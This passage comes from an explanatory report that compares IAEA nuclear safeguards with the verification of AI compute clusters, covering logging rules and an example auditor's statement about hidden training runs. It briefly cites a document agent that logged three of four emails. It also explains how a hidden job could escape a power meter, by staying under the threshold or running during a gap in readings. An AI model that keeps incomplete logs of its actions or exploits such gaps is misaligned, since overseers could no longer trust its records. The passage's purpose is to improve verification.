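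The agency also plans where to focus its inspections. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how experts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a weapon, including routes that use secret facilities. They sort the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors put more effort into the shorter routes and those with more sensitive material. A verifier of AI systems could set priorities in the same way, by estimating how long a hidden training run of a given size would take on a given number of chips.

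The latest results cover 2025. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), summarises them for the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

| Agreements in force | States | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
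| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only (Iran) | 1 | The same, but only for facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | No conclusion |

75 of 138 eligible states have the broader conclusion, about the same as in the two previous years. For states without an additional protocol, the agency says it can't give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material.

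### Saying less when access is missing

The 11 states in the last row have an old *small quantities protocol*, an exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material. It excuses them from submitting an initial inventory and suspends the agency's right to inspect them. In its statement for 2023, the agency said it would stop drawing conclusions about states with the old protocol. It made the change because of the limits on what it could check, and did not accuse any of these states of hiding material.

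Ukraine does not have the broader conclusion either. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern, and the agency still reached a weaker conclusion about Ukraine for 2025.

Inspectors have had no access to the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025. The material there includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The director general of the IAEA (2026) told the board in June that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of this material. The phrase describes a gap in the inspectors' knowledge and doesn't imply that Iran moved the uranium or that it stayed in place.

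The phrase "continuity of knowledge" would be useful for AI clusters too. If a network tap fails for an hour, the verifier loses continuity of knowledge about the traffic. Restarting the tap restores the record from then on, but someone may have sent a model out of the cluster during the gap.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find evidence long after the event. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found processed uranium particles at an undeclared site in Iran and were still discussing them with Iran in 2023. The agency also still considered it "very likely" that a building in Syria, destroyed in 2007, had been an undeclared reactor. But an operator can overwrite a chip's memory in seconds, and no laboratory can then tell from a sample of the chip which model it trained.

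Chips can also be switched to a different use faster than uranium can. Turning declared uranium into material for a weapon takes time and special facilities, but a cluster can run a hidden job and return to its declared work within the hour, with every chip still in place. Counting chips and checking seals can show that nobody has removed the machines, but the verifier needs continuous measurements to learn about the work they did.

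Copying is also much easier with AI. If someone takes uranium from a store, measuring what remains can reveal the loss. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so checking the original does not reveal that it was copied.

The threshold for concern is also more stable for nuclear material than for computation. The IAEA's threshold is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, but a statement that no large computing job ran becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve, even if it remains true.

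### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on this subject that Zhao and colleagues discuss. Its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". In July 2026, the EU postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

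Article 12 requires a system to be able to keep a log. It doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and it doesn't require an independent record to compare with the log. The document agent that logged three emails out of four could have had every recording function the article describes.

Two technical standards are meant to add detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval at the end of September. Zhao and colleagues did not have access to either text, so their finding that current guidance leaves these questions open does not cover the two standards. A company that plans to rely on either standard should check whether it requires a comparison with a record the operator doesn't write.

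The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has several relevant drafts, but they bind only those who choose to implement them. Zhao and colleagues examined the September 2026 draft of AIMS, a design for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which protects their integrity. It also lists seven fields that each record must contain, but these don't include details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore have an entry for every email without showing whether each went to an approved address.

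Shaw cites two other IETF drafts that go further by requiring a system to store a record safely before it answers a request, as Shaw's own test system did. The signed completeness statements in the draft audit-trail format add only the operator's own assurance that the record is complete.

None of these requirements provides independent evidence that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues suggest a rule that would come closer. For every type of important action, the operator would name a second writer, such as a gateway, and regularly compare the two records. To protect privacy, the second record would contain only the details needed for the comparison. This would be considerably better than tamper-evidence alone if no action could bypass the second writer.

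### A statement for the idle cluster

Suppose an inspector has to report on a thousand chips that the operator says were idle between 14:00 and 15:00. Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* if four things are settled before the verdict: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The inspector should therefore choose in advance how large a hidden job must be to count.

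A limit of 100 *chip-hours*, equivalent to 100 chips working for an hour, would be reasonable here. Variation in the chips' idle power could hide about fifty busy chips, so a much lower limit would be hard to defend. With readings and test results invented for this example, the inspector could write:

> We looked for unlogged jobs of at least 100 chip-hours on the 1,000 H100 chips in Hall B between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March 2026. The operator's log lists no job in that hour. Our own meter on the chips' power supply recorded 80 kilowatt-hours. In earlier tests, the idle chips used 65 to 98 kilowatt-hours in an hour, and a job of 100 chip-hours added about 62. We found no indication of an unlogged job of this size. We also ran 60 test jobs of 100 chip-hours and detected all of them from the meter readings, which gives us 95 per cent confidence that our method misses fewer than one in 20 jobs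 like these. We assume that the chips had no power source that bypassed our meter, that nobody tampered with the meter, and that a hidden job would use as much power as our test jobs. We draw no conclusion about smaller jobs or other machines.

A less careful inspector might use the same evidence to write:

> We have verified the operator's tamper-proof log and independent power data. They show with 95 per cent certainty that the cluster was idle and that no undeclared AI training took place.

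The second version omits which machines were measured and when. A reader could take "no undeclared AI training took place" to cover the operator's other buildings or the whole month, although the inspector measured one hall for one hour.

It also overstates what the "tamper-proof" log shows, since the evidence against a hidden job comes from the meter. The first version includes the meter reading and the range for idle chips, so another expert can check the reasoning or object that the range is wrong.

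An inspector who calls the chips idle claims more than the measurements can support, because a job that used twenty chips for the hour would have added only about 12 kilowatt-hours, which normal variation could hide. Small jobs can also add up. If an operator hid 99 chip-hours of work every hour for 30 days, the total would be about 71,000 chip-hours, even though an inspector could truthfully state for each hour that no job used 100 chip-hours or more. An inspector who cares about the monthly total needs a limit for the whole month.

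The first version uses "95 per cent" to describe how well the method performed in tests, while the second presents it as the probability that the cluster was idle. That probability also depends on how likely a hidden job was before the reading. Suppose the method misses one job in 20 and never raises a false alarm. If the inspector initially thought there was a one in ten chance of a large hidden job, a clean reading reduces it to about 1 in 180. If other intelligence had put the chance at nine in ten, it would still be about three in ten after the same reading.

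The second version also leaves out the assumptions. A regulator who reads the first learns that a power source behind the meter would matter, and can ask whether anyone searched for a generator.

The inspector would have to change the statement if the meter had stopped working for part of the hour. A thousand chips can do 100 chip-hours of work in six minutes, so even a six-minute gap could hide a job of the size the inspector was looking for. The verdict would be "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to name the record that would have settled the question, in this case the missing meter readings, and to report its loss as a separate finding. The loss alone would not show that the operator had run anything.
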